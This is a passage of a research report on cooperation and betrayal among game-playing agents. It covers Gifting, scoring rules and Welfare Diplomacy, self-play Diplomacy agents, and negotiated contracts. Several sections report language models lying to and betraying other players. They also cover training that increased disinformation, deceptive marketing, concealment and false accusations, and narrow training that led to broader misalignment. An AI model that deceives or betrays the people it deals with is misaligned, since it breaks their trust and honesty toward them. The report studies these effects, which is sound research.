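| Matching | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ordinary learning fails in both Matching, which has only fear, and Odd One Out, which has only greed. In Matching, if the partner cooperates with probability *y*, cooperating earns *y*/2 and defecting earns *y*/2 + (1 − *y*)/3. Defecting is better unless the partner is certain to cooperate, so both players gradually learn to defect, and each earns a third instead of the half they would get by cooperating.

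In Odd One Out, if a learner's partner cooperates with probability *y*, cooperating earns the learner *y*/3 and defecting earns *y*, so defecting is better whenever the partner might cooperate. Both learners tend towards constant defection, which gives them nothing and the stubborn player the whole prize. They could have averaged 3/8 each by cooperating three quarters of the time, or a half each by taking turns to win. Hughes and colleagues also found that small differences in starting policies or learning rates led to very different learning trajectories in this game.

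### Gifts, contracts and fines

Hughes and colleagues then tested a longer game, Gifting, in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of their original chips to another player or discards it. The game ends when all the original chips are gone, and whoever has received the most chips wins a prize of 1. Players who tie for first share it.

If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get a third each. This is an equilibrium because no player can gain by being the only one to give a chip away. Two players who swap chips would get a half each, but either could do better still by accepting a chip and giving none back.

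Three independent learners quickly stopped giving and settled on the three-way draw. They used a standard actor-critic method and a neural network with memory, so they could have tracked who had given chips to whom. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied the first learner's gifts, the first learner learned to give, and the two shared the prize. Sandholm and Crites had found the same contrast in the prisoner's dilemma between playing a fixed tit-for-tat partner and playing another learner. The learners could benefit from a partner that already reciprocated, but they didn't develop reciprocity among themselves.

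The researchers next let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. When only two of the three agents could sign, they consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and the outcome kept changing during training. The agents discarded less and signed more contracts. In 50 test games, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

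In a second version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that didn't do what it had promised within six time steps received a penalty of 1, equal to the entire prize. At first this discouraged agents from signing any contracts. An untrained agent acts almost at random and breaks most of its promises, so it learns that contracts get it penalized before it learns how to keep them. The researchers solved this by making agents propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training.

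With this change, the agents first signed contracts in which both promised not to give chips. Later they learned the value of giving chips to each other, and two of them would finish with half each and the third with nothing. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents still broke their promises.

Hughes and colleagues compare the flow of chips to a rise in a country's economic output, though they warn that the model is only a toy. The comparison is partly misleading because the prize is 1 whether or not anyone trades. Contracts let two players take the third one's share, but didn't make the three richer as a group. The game also enforced every contract and collected every fine, so the experiment shows that learners can use an enforcement system, but not that they can build one. Later experiments test whether Diplomacy agents keep the agreements they negotiate.

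### How scoring sets the price of betrayal

A fine penalises a player for breaking an agreement, while the scoring rule determines how much the player gains by breaking it. The scoring rule matters in Diplomacy because many games end in a draw, and organisers must decide how to divide the points. Mukobi and colleagues describe two rules used by the online platform webDiplomacy. Under both, a player who reaches 18 supply centres takes all the points. In a draw, one rule splits the points equally among the surviving players. The other, sum-of-squares scoring, gives each player a share equal to the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players.

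Suppose three players are left with 10, 10 and 14 centres, and the first two are allies. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the first player would get

10² / (10² + 10² + 14²) = 100/396 ≈ 0.25.

If the first player takes three centres from the ally, the position becomes 13, 7 and 14, and the share rises to

13² / (13² + 7² + 14²) = 169/414 ≈ 0.41.

The ally's share falls from 0.25 to 0.12, while the third player's hardly changes. The table compares this with equal-draw scoring and with winner-takes-all scoring, a stricter rule under which a draw is worth nothing.

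| Scoring rule | First player's share at 10, 10, 14 | First player's share at 13, 7, 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Equal draw | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Winner takes all | 0 | 0 |

Under equal-draw scoring, the three stolen centres matter only if they help the first player reach 18 or eliminate somebody. If the two allies eliminate the third player and stop at 17 centres each, their shares rise from a third to a half. The rule therefore reduces the incentive to take centres from an ally who will survive, but it also gives any two players a reason to eliminate the third.

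Alliances are hardest to sustain under winner-takes-all scoring. Two allies can't both win, and a draw gives neither any points. As one approaches the 18 centres needed to win, the other must stop it or lose. Taking three centres from an ally is worth however much it raises a player's chance of winning.

Sum-of-squares scoring rewards every captured centre, whether or not it belonged to an ally. If the first player took the three centres from the leader instead, the position would be 13, 10 and 11, and the first player's share would be 0.43, slightly more than from the betrayal. But an ally is often easier to attack, because players leave fewer armies on a border with a neighbour they trust.

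These figures hold only if the game ends straight after the betrayal. If it continues, the betrayed ally can retaliate by helping the leader. Suppose the leader takes four centres from the betrayer, leaving the betrayer with 9, the ally with 7 and the leader with 18. The leader wins the whole pot, and the betrayer gets nothing. If loyalty would have brought a safe 0.25, betrayal has the higher expected score only if the chance of this retaliation is below about 38 per cent, since 0.62 × 0.41 is about 0.25. But the betrayed ally also loses its remaining 0.12 by retaliating. A player who cares only about the current game may therefore not carry out the threat, and betrayal is most tempting near the end, when there is little time to respond.

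None of these rules lets all the players gain together, because each divides a fixed total. Mukobi and colleagues consider a general-sum alternative in which the game ends after a set number of turns and each player scores, for example, the square root of their number of centres. If two allies held ten centres each, a player who took three from the other would raise their own score from 3.16 to 3.61 but lower the ally's to 2.65, so their combined score would fall. The researchers suspected that players would simply occupy the neutral centres and then stand still, which would be peaceful but require little skill at cooperating.

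### Welfare Diplomacy

Mukobi and colleagues therefore changed the players' goal. In Welfare Diplomacy, each player receives points every winter equal to the number of centres they control minus their number of military units. A player with five centres and three units earns two points that year. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise their own total, so nobody wins the game as a whole.

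This makes the game general-sum. If the seven players own all 34 centres and keep one unit per centre, nobody earns anything. If they all disband their units, they earn 34 points a year between them. But a player without units can't defend its centres, and a neighbour can rearm and take them.

The researchers proved that peace can be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes a neutral centre, and everyone disarms in the same winter. If a player breaks the plan, the others seize that player's centres. Disarming a year earlier makes everyone better off but requires more cooperation, because the others must be able to rearm and act together against an attacker. The plan fails if they disarm two years before the end, because an attacker can then gain and the others don't have enough time left to punish it.

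Mukobi and colleagues used Nash welfare as their main measure, which is the product of the seven players' average points per year. In their best peaceful plan, six players take five centres each, Italy takes four, and all disband their units in the first winter. This gives a geometric mean (the seventh root of the product) of about 4.8. Unlike a simple total, Nash welfare reflects the harm to a player whom the others exclude. If six players divided all the centres and left the seventh with nothing, the total would still be 34 points a year, but Nash welfare would be zero.

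The researchers tested language models that were current in 2023, giving them instructions but no training in the game. In each game, seven copies of one model played for ten in-game years. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players who chose their orders at random, while many of the other models did the same or worse. GPT-4 players captured neutral centres, soon began to disband their units and very rarely tried to enter another player's territory. Players built in the same way took centres from each other much less often under the welfare rules than in standard Diplomacy.

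The peaceful players were easy to exploit. The researchers built an attacker that behaved like the other GPT-4 players until those players had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning on standard Diplomacy without messages. Once it held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it switched back, disbanded its units and collected points.

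A single attacker could profit by itself. Its victims failed to defend against obvious threats, kept disarming beside an aggressive neighbour and assumed peaceful motives long after the attacks began. When two attackers played, the less successful one gained less than a lone attacker did, because the two had to share the conquered centres. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of attackers, so the size of these gains is uncertain. But the records of play show the weakness we would expect from the proof. The models followed the peaceful half of the equilibrium, in which everybody disarms, but lacked the threat of retaliation that keeps it stable.

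Later work has used newer models but hasn't settled whether they defend themselves better. In *DSGBench*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took their Diplomacy environment from Mukobi and colleagues and tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5. GPT-4o scored highest for team collaboration, but this score combines Diplomacy with Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, so it doesn't measure how well a model protects a peace agreement.

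Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, ran Welfare Diplomacy with seven copies of the more recent Gemma-4-31B. Games lasted four years, with five rounds of messages before each set of orders. Players achieved higher Nash welfare when they could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged random ones or none. Mukobi and colleagues had also found that more rounds of messages led to higher welfare.

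The later experiment also tested the effect of less reliable messages. Four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a program translated between them. Average welfare stayed fairly stable, but the number of failed orders and contested provinces varied more. In 46 cases, the program translated "disarmament" as its opposite. Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts, though the correlation was modest and doesn't establish that the errors caused the conflicts. All seven players were copies of one model and none had instructions to attack, so the experiment measured how well the model cooperates with itself and didn't test how it would respond to an exploiter.

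### Does zero-sum training teach betrayal?

Mukobi and colleagues argue that standard Diplomacy encourages deception, betrayal and collusion. The scoring example supports part of this, since a player can gain by taking centres from an ally. But the gain is much smaller under some zero-sum rules than under others, and agents may not learn to betray even when they would gain from it. The independent learners in Gifting never learned to betray an ally, because they stopped giving before there was any trust to exploit. Agents can also learn to deceive without a zero-sum payoff. Piche and colleagues trained their models on general-sum games, and one of those models still learned to lie to a partner that believed it.

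The models took more centres from each other in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy, but they had not been trained under either set of rules. The difference therefore shows how the models responded to the goal they were given, not a habit they had acquired from zero-sum play. The same is true of Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), which reports that the most successful models lied to and betrayed other players. Every pitted existing models against each other instead of training new ones.

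Training for competitive success can increase deception within the task itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences, then measured deception in the same kinds of task. A 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. Vote shares are zero-sum, but sales need not be, so competition for an audience may matter more here than a fixed total.

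Zero-sum training teaches betrayal as a general habit only if the behaviour also appears in other tasks. The closest evidence comes from *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, in which He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three games where a hidden minority tries to escape detection by the majority. In Werewolves, for example, two werewolves pose as villagers while everyone votes on whom to execute. The model learned first from the winning turns of stronger models, then through reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether its team won.

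The researchers then tested the model in ordinary assistant conversations that gave it a reason to hide unfavourable information. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62 per cent of them, which fell to 47 per cent after it had been trained to imitate winning turns and to 31 per cent after reinforcement learning. But during reinforcement learning, partial lies, such as concealment and evasive answers, rose from 27 to 45 per cent, and the share of truthful responses did not change significantly.

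The same shift occurred inside the games. During reinforcement learning, the share of the hidden players' speeches that contained a known falsehood fell from 13 to 7 per cent, while the share that accused somebody they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Such an accusation is safer than a false statement of fact because the other players can't check it against the record of the game.

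This is evidence that a way of deceiving can carry over from a win-or-lose game to another task. It is weaker evidence about betrayal, because the teams in these games are fixed and a player never has to decide whether to abandon an ally. Teamwork also carried over better than deception to an opponent the model had not met in training. Against that opponent, the majority side's win rate rose from 41 to 57 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the hidden side's stayed at 37.5 per cent.

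Narrow training can have broader effects even when the task involves no competition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models became more broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers in a narrow domain. This makes it more plausible that an agent could learn a general habit of betrayal from a zero-sum game. But if an agent's behaviour changes after zero-sum training, the zero-sum payoff may not be the cause.

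To isolate the effect of the payoff, a researcher would have to train two copies of the same model on the same Diplomacy map, one with sum-of-squares scoring and the other with welfare points. Both copies could then be given a new task with a trusting partner to compare how often they betray that partner. None of these experiments made that comparison, so it is still unknown whether zero-sum training produces a lasting tendency to betray.

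## What do agents learn from self-play in Diplomacy without messages?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers trained several agents to play no-press Diplomacy, always under zero-sum scoring. Most of these agents started by imitating human games, while one learned entirely through self-play. Comparing them helps separate the cooperation that agents learn through play from the cooperation they copy from people. Without messages, players help and signal to each other mainly through support orders, so the most direct evidence of cooperation is how often an agent supports other powers' units and how often that support makes a difference.

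### Imitation followed by self-play

The first of these agents was DipNet, a neural network that Paquette and colleagues trained on about 156,000 human games. They used imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict the orders a human player gave in each position and receives no reward for winning. When its input included the orders a player had already given to other units, DipNet predicted 61 per cent of the remaining orders correctly. About two thirds of the games were full-press Diplomacy, but the data did not include the messages.

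The researchers then trained a copy of this network by self-play for about a million steps, using an actor-critic method. Half of the reward came from supply centres: an agent earned a point for each centre it gained and lost a point for each one it lost. The other half came at the end of the game, when a winner received 34 points or the players in a draw split 34 points in proportion to their centres. Agents received no direct reward for helping another power, but they immediately earned a point for taking a centre, even from an ally.

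To measure cooperation, Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games for each agent, with copies of the agent playing all seven powers. They calculated the share of support orders that went to another power's units, and the share of those supports that were effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column of the table is the product of the two shares.

| Games | Supports given to other powers | Effective share of those supports | Effective supports for others per 1,000 supports |
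|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |

After reinforcement learning through self-play, DipNet gave a larger share of its supports to other powers, but the proportion of those supports that were effective fell by about half. Overall, it gave other powers about a third fewer effective supports.

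The first column alone is a poor measure of cooperation. A version of the network that could not see the board gave 12.1 per cent of its supports to other powers, but only 0.62 per cent of those were effective. It had learned that people often support each other, but not when this is useful. An ineffective support can also be a deliberate signal, which may be why people playing without messages gave so many ineffective ones. The imitation agent's supports were effective more often than theirs, perhaps because it had learned mostly from people who could talk to each other. The comparison covers only one self-play agent and gives no margins of error.

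### A second measurement

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, also started from imitation but trained their program differently. For each decision, the program sampled 16 possible actions for a player and two combinations of actions the other players might take. A value network, which estimates how well each power will do from a given position, scored the results, and the program chose the action with the highest average score. The researchers generated many games this way, trained a new network to imitate the improved choices, and repeated the process.

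In one version, each new network learned to beat the one before it. This can lead to cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always beats the opponent's last move never settles on a strategy. Other versions therefore learned to respond to a mixture of all the earlier networks.

The researchers compared agents by playing one copy of an agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should score one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. The self-play version of DipNet scored 15.1 per cent against six copies of the imitation version, so self-play had hardly improved it. The strongest of the new agents scored 19.4 per cent against the same opponents. One imitation DipNet scored 0.8 per cent against six of the new agents.

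Anthony and colleagues found that their new agents supported other powers' attacks much more often than the imitation agents did, but supported other powers' stationary units much less often. A smaller share of the pairs of powers close enough to attack each other were at peace in any given turn. Whether a pair was fighting in one turn predicted whether it would be fighting in the next about as well as it did for the imitation agents. The new agents therefore seem to have learned to attack together more than to leave each other alone, which is the kind of cooperation that zero-sum scoring rewards.

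An agent trained with the actor-critic method supported other powers less often than the imitation agents did, but a larger share of its supports succeeded. Anthony and colleagues measured support differently from Paquette and colleagues, which may explain why their results look opposite. Paquette and colleagues calculated supports for other powers as a share of all supports, whereas Anthony and colleagues calculated them as a share of all actions. An agent that gives fewer supports overall can therefore support others in a smaller share of its actions, even if a larger share of its supports goes to them. Anthony and colleagues also counted a support as successful if the other unit did what the support assumed, so supporting a stationary unit that nobody attacks is successful by their definition but not effective by Paquette and colleagues' definition.

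The two studies do not show that reinforcement learning has a consistent effect on how much agents support each other. Their findings on the quality of that support are more alike, since the self-play DipNet gave less useful help and all of Anthony and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents were less peaceful than the imitation agents.

### SearchBot

An agent can also improve on imitation by calculating during the game. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which used no reinforcement learning. It started from a network that imitated above-average players in about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy.

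On each turn, SearchBot lists the actions to which this network gives the highest probability for each power. It then treats the turn as a small game in which every power chooses from its list, and looks for an equilibrium by regret matching. Regret matching simulates the turn hundreds or thousands of times. After each simulation, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much more a power would have earned so far by always choosing that action. In the next simulation, the power chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. For example, if Italy's three actions have regrets of 6, 3 and −2, Italy plays the first with probability two thirds, the second with probability one third and the third not at all.

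SearchBot estimates the value of a combination of actions by simulating the game for two or three movement phases, assuming every player behaves as the imitation network predicts. A value network then estimates the final scores.

SearchBot averaged 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games against people and ranked 17th among 901 players on the site. Two of the world's leading players tried to find weaknesses in DipNet and SearchBot by playing repeatedly against six copies of one or the other. They averaged 39.1 per cent against DipNet but only 5.7 per cent against SearchBot. A program trained to exploit a faster network that imitated SearchBot scored at least 42 per cent against six copies of that network, though Gray and colleagues expect SearchBot itself to be harder to exploit.

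SearchBot's cooperation depends on human data because it considers only actions that people are likely to take and uses the imitation network to predict what happens afterwards. When it considers betraying an ally, it can account for retaliation only to the extent that the imitation network predicts it or the value network's estimate reflects it.

This may help explain a weakness in the endgame. When one power was close to winning, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed to unite with. Gray and colleagues suggest several causes. SearchBot's list of actions may contain nothing that would stop the leader, and it had less training data for late positions. The network's input also includes only the board and the latest orders, so it may predict badly how other players will respond to being attacked. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a game in which SearchBot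 played France and kept attacking Germany instead of helping to prevent another power's victory. In another game, he thought SearchBot had successfully signalled an alliance between Russia and Turkey.

### Learning without human games

All these agents inherited something from people, so they cannot show what self-play would produce alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, therefore trained an agent called DORA without any human data. It has two networks, both of which start with random settings. A value network predicts each power's final score, and a proposal network suggests actions. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

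1. It samples 250 actions for each power from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely ones.
2. It uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among these actions, with the value network scoring the positions they lead to.
3. It makes small changes to promising actions, such as giving new orders to the units around one province. If a changed action would do clearly better against the other powers' current choices, the program adds it to the list and calculates the equilibrium again.
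4. Each power plays its part of the equilibrium, except that it chooses at random from its proposed actions 10 per cent of the time, and more often in the first two turns.
5. The program uses the results to train both networks.

The third step is necessary because the program cannot check every possible action, and the proposal network may never propose a good action to which it assigns a low probability. Game theorists call this way of adding new best replies "double oracle", the source of the "DO" in DORA.

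The value network learns according to the rule

*V*(*s*) ← (1 − *α*)*V*(*s*) + *α*[*r*(*s*) + *γ* Σ *σ*(*a*)*V*(*f*(*s*, *a*))].

Here, *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of position *s*, *α* is the step size, *r* is any immediate reward and *γ* is the discount factor. The sum runs over every combination *a* of the players' actions. Each combination has probability *σ*(*a*) in the equilibrium and leads to position *f*(*s*, *a*). For example, suppose France's position has an estimated value of 0.20, but the positions that follow in equilibrium average 0.30. With a step size of 0.1, no immediate reward and no discounting, the estimate rises to 0.21. The rule resembles the Q-learning described earlier, except that it uses the value of an equilibrium instead of the best value a single agent could obtain. The proposal network learns to suggest actions in proportion to their equilibrium probabilities.

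The researchers first tested this approach on a two-player version of Diplomacy, in which France fights Austria. An idealised form of the algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium in such games. In play against top human players, DORA averaged 87 per cent over 26 games. The proof does not extend to the seven-player game, and the results there were very different. The table shows the average score of a single agent against six copies of another, under the sum-of-squares scoring described earlier.

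| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Neither DORA nor SearchBot was simply the better player, because each did badly when it played alone against six copies of the other. A lone DORA scored below the 14.3 per cent expected if all seven players were equal, and a lone SearchBot also failed to beat six DORAs.

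The last two rows are the clearest evidence, because the two DORAs learned by the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. This suggests that each run had learned its own conventions, by the test described at the start of the report. A lone agent loses far more in these games than each of its opponents gains. When it scores 3.2 per cent, the six others share the remaining 96.8 per cent, or about 16.1 per cent each.

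### Why matching support orders create incompatible conventions

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this result to how support works. A support order must match the supported unit's order exactly, so two players who want to cooperate can still fail if they expect to do so in different ways.

In the earlier example, France has an army in Marseilles, Italy has one in Gascony and Germany has one in Burgundy. France and Italy both want to drive the German army out, and either can attack with the other's support. Germany's army stays where it is, and no other country interferes.

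| | Italy attacks Burgundy | Italy supports a French attack |
|---|---|---|
| France attacks Burgundy | Both attacks fail | France takes Burgundy |
| France supports an Italian attack | Italy takes Burgundy | Nobody attacks |

The alliance succeeds only if one player attacks and the other supports, and either player can be the attacker. Two unsupported attacks fail, and two supports do nothing because neither player has ordered an attack.

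Suppose that in one training run France always attacks and Italy always supports, while in another run they do the reverse. Both arrangements work well. But if the French player comes from the first run and the Italian player from the second, both attack. If we swap the runs, both give support and neither attacks. Neither mixed pair can take Burgundy, even though all four players have learned to cooperate.

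Players without messages cannot agree in advance on choices such as which neighbour to attack, which units to use and when to begin. A failed attempt to cooperate may also look like a refusal. France, for example, sees only that the Italian army did not support its attack. A mismatch between conventions can therefore have the same immediate effect as a broken promise, even when neither player tried to exploit the other.

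We cannot tell from the one-against-six scores how much of the problem comes from support orders. Copies of one agent may also be better at predicting each other's attacks and retreats. But the two DORA runs show that good play in one group of agents does not guarantee good play in another.

Starting from human games does not entirely solve the problem, because more self-play can still make an agent a worse partner and opponent for agents that play like people. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent whose networks began by imitating people and whose proposal network stayed fixed during the training games. Against six copies of SearchBot, which plays like a person, it scored 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When the proposal network could change, the scores were lower still, at 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after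 300,000.

### Keeping self-play close to human play

If self-play moves agents away from human conventions, one remedy is to penalise them for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this with an extension of piKL, a search method that Jacob and colleagues had introduced earlier. In piKL, each player tries to maximise

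expected reward − *λ* × *D*(*π*, *τ*).

Here, *π* is the player's policy, *τ* is a policy that imitates people, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The distance *D*, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

*D*(*π*, *τ*) = Σ *π*(*a*) log(*π*(*a*)/*τ*(*a*)).

This is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows quickly when the player often chooses actions that people rarely choose. After many rounds of search, the probability of an action *a* is approximately proportional to

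*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's average reward in the search. Suppose people choose a familiar action 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent of the time. The familiar action has an expected score of 0.20 and the unusual one 0.25. The formula gives these results:

| Weight of the penalty (*λ*) | Probability of the unusual action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
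| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | more than 99.9% |

With a large weight, the agent therefore imitates people, and with a small one it follows them only when doing so barely lowers its expected score. If two actions have the same expected score, the exponential terms cancel and the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people would. This helps with the Burgundy problem, because when either arrangement would work equally well, the agent usually picks the one that people normally use. The search assumes that the other players also stay near human play, so it usually gives the familiar arrangement a higher expected score too.

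Bakhtin and colleagues replaced regret matching in DORA's training loop with this method and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Diplodocus draws the weight at random from several values, because some people play more predictably than others. Diplodocus-High trained with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. In games, both versions assume that other players follow human habits to varying degrees. After the first turn, they choose their own orders with a weight of only 0.0001, which leaves them free to depart from those habits when doing so helps them.

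The researchers tested the agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Besides the two versions of Diplodocus, the tournament included DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best reply to a policy that imitates people. The ranking covers the 43 participants, counting both people and agents, who played at least five games.

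| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The margins are one standard error, so the tournament does not establish that Diplodocus plays better than the best people or even BRBot. But the difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 percentage points, or about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

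DORA also lacked human data at the start, so its poor result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A separate test against a varied group of mostly human-like agents gives a better comparison. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 per cent. An agent with the same network design that started from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15 per cent, about the same as DORA's 13. Without the penalty, agents also became worse at predicting human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate.

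Three expert players then judged each agent's play without knowing which agent it was. All three most wanted to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus, but they disagreed about which version and about how cooperative the agents were. One called Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate low, while another called it very strong. The first expert praised Diplodocus-Low's support for other players but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, which sometimes wasted the effort it had put into them. The same expert thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would do and failed to allow for their desire for revenge.

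### How much was learned in play?

Agents learned to coordinate with people mostly from human data. Another test of this comes from Anthony and colleagues, who varied where their agents' possible actions came from during training. Some agents considered only actions from the original imitation network, while others considered only those from their own latest network. The table shows the agents' average scores against two kinds of opponents.

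| Source of actions during training | Against six imitation DipNets | Against six agents trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Latest trained network | 13.7% | 14.4% |

All these agents started from the same human data and learned by closely related methods. Those that kept drawing on human play did almost twice as well as the others among human-like opponents, but worse among opponents that had moved away from human play.

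Later work still relies on human play but needs less data. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on games played by DipNet, using piKL to calculate the value of each action and DipNet as the model of human play. They estimate that they needed only 1.5 per cent as much data as Cicero, Meta's negotiating agent, which also uses a form of piKL. Their agent still outperformed Cicero in games without messages. But its knowledge of how people coordinate came at least partly through DipNet, and the language model may also have learned some of it from human writing.

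Self-play taught the agents things that they could not have copied. DORA had no human games to imitate, so whatever its players expected of each other must have developed during training. The agents of Anthony and colleagues also learned to support other powers' attacks more often than the imitation agents they started from. This suggests that the agents learned to coordinate, but it doesn't show that they learned reciprocity or a norm. An agent may support an attack because it weakens a common enemy, even if the other power has never helped it.

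We can't say exactly how much of the observed coordination came from imitating people and how much from self-play, because the studies measured different things. DipNet's imitation version learned all its cooperation from people, and self-play then reduced the number of effective supports by about a third. DORA would be the best case for cooperation learned entirely through self-play, but the published comparisons are of scores. Counting the effective supports between DORA's players, as Paquette and colleagues did for DipNet, would show how much they help each other. The scripted-partner test described earlier would show whether that help is reciprocal.

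## Do agents that negotiate agreements keep them?

Two allies who can talk before writing their orders don't have to guess which of them will attack Burgundy and which will support the attack. But once they have agreed, either may gain by breaking the agreement. Kramár and colleagues studied both effects by adding a simple form of negotiation to agents that already played Diplomacy without messages. The agents kept their agreements when programmed to, and almost always kept them when the other players would punish a breach.

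Some earlier negotiating programs avoided the problem of broken agreements. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a Diplomacy program that uses BANDANA, a software framework in which players propose deals about future orders and must keep any they accept. The contracts that Hughes and colleagues tested in Gifting also relied on the game to enforce them or collect a fine. Kramár and colleagues also first made agreements binding, then let agents break them, as the rules of Diplomacy allow.

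### What the agents can agree on

In these experiments, an action is the set of orders a player gives to all its units in one turn. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the sets of legal actions for two players. A contract is a pair of subsets, *R*₁ ⊆ *A*₁ and *R*₂ ⊆ *A*₂, and each player agrees to choose its next action from its own subset. Any action outside that subset breaks the contract. For example, Red might agree not to move from Ruhr to Burgundy and to move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green agrees to move from Brest to Gascony. Both can still order their other units as they like.

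An agent keeps a contract by setting the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scaling up the probabilities of the others. Suppose its policy would choose three actions with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the contract rules out the first. The agent then chooses the other two with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent.

Each contract covers two players and one turn, so a long alliance consists of many contracts. The researchers tested two protocols for agreeing on them.

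Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, any two players can agree to only one contract, which in these experiments was peace for the coming turn. Peace means that neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or stay in a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it. A player can be at peace with several others at once, and must then follow the restrictions of every contract.

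Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract specifies every order that both players will give. Each player may offer one contract to each of the other six. It then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they pick the same one. A player may also say it would accept either of the two contracts that it and another player have offered each other. If both players do this but rank the contracts differently, the program chooses one at random. Because each player can have only one partner per turn, players compete for partners, and an offer that mostly benefits the proposer is likely to lose to a better one.

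### Choosing a deal

The agents evaluate contracts by simulating the next turn. For a peace contract, an agent samples possible turns in which both players follow their usual policies, and turns in which both keep the peace. A value network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting position. The agent proposes peace if its average chance is higher with the contract than without it.

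A Propose-Choose contract is harder to select because there are so many possibilities, and the other player must want it too. The agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises

(*d*₁ − *b*₁) × (*d*₂ − *b*₂).

Here, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the two players receive under the deal, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are what they would receive without it. If either player would do worse under the deal, its gain counts as zero, so the product is zero.

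Suppose France has a 12 per cent chance of winning without a deal and Italy has a 10 per cent chance. They are considering four contracts. The last column shows what happens if Germany offers Italy another deal that would raise Italy's chance to 12 per cent.

| Contract | France's chance | Italy's chance | Product of gains | Product if Italy has the German offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 11% | 8 × 1 = 8 | 0 |
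| B | 16% | 13% | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| C | 14% | 15% | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| D | 22% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Without the German offer, the solution is B. Contract A would raise the two players' combined chances by more (9 points instead of 7), but it would give nearly all the gain to France. With the German offer, the solution is C, which is better for Italy. A player with a good alternative can therefore get better terms.

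This rule suits negotiation because it never selects a deal if another would be better for both players, it treats them equally if their options are symmetrical, and its choice doesn't depend on the units in which either player measures its payoff. But it accounts for only the two players who are negotiating. In Diplomacy, any increase in their combined chance of winning reduces that of the other five players.

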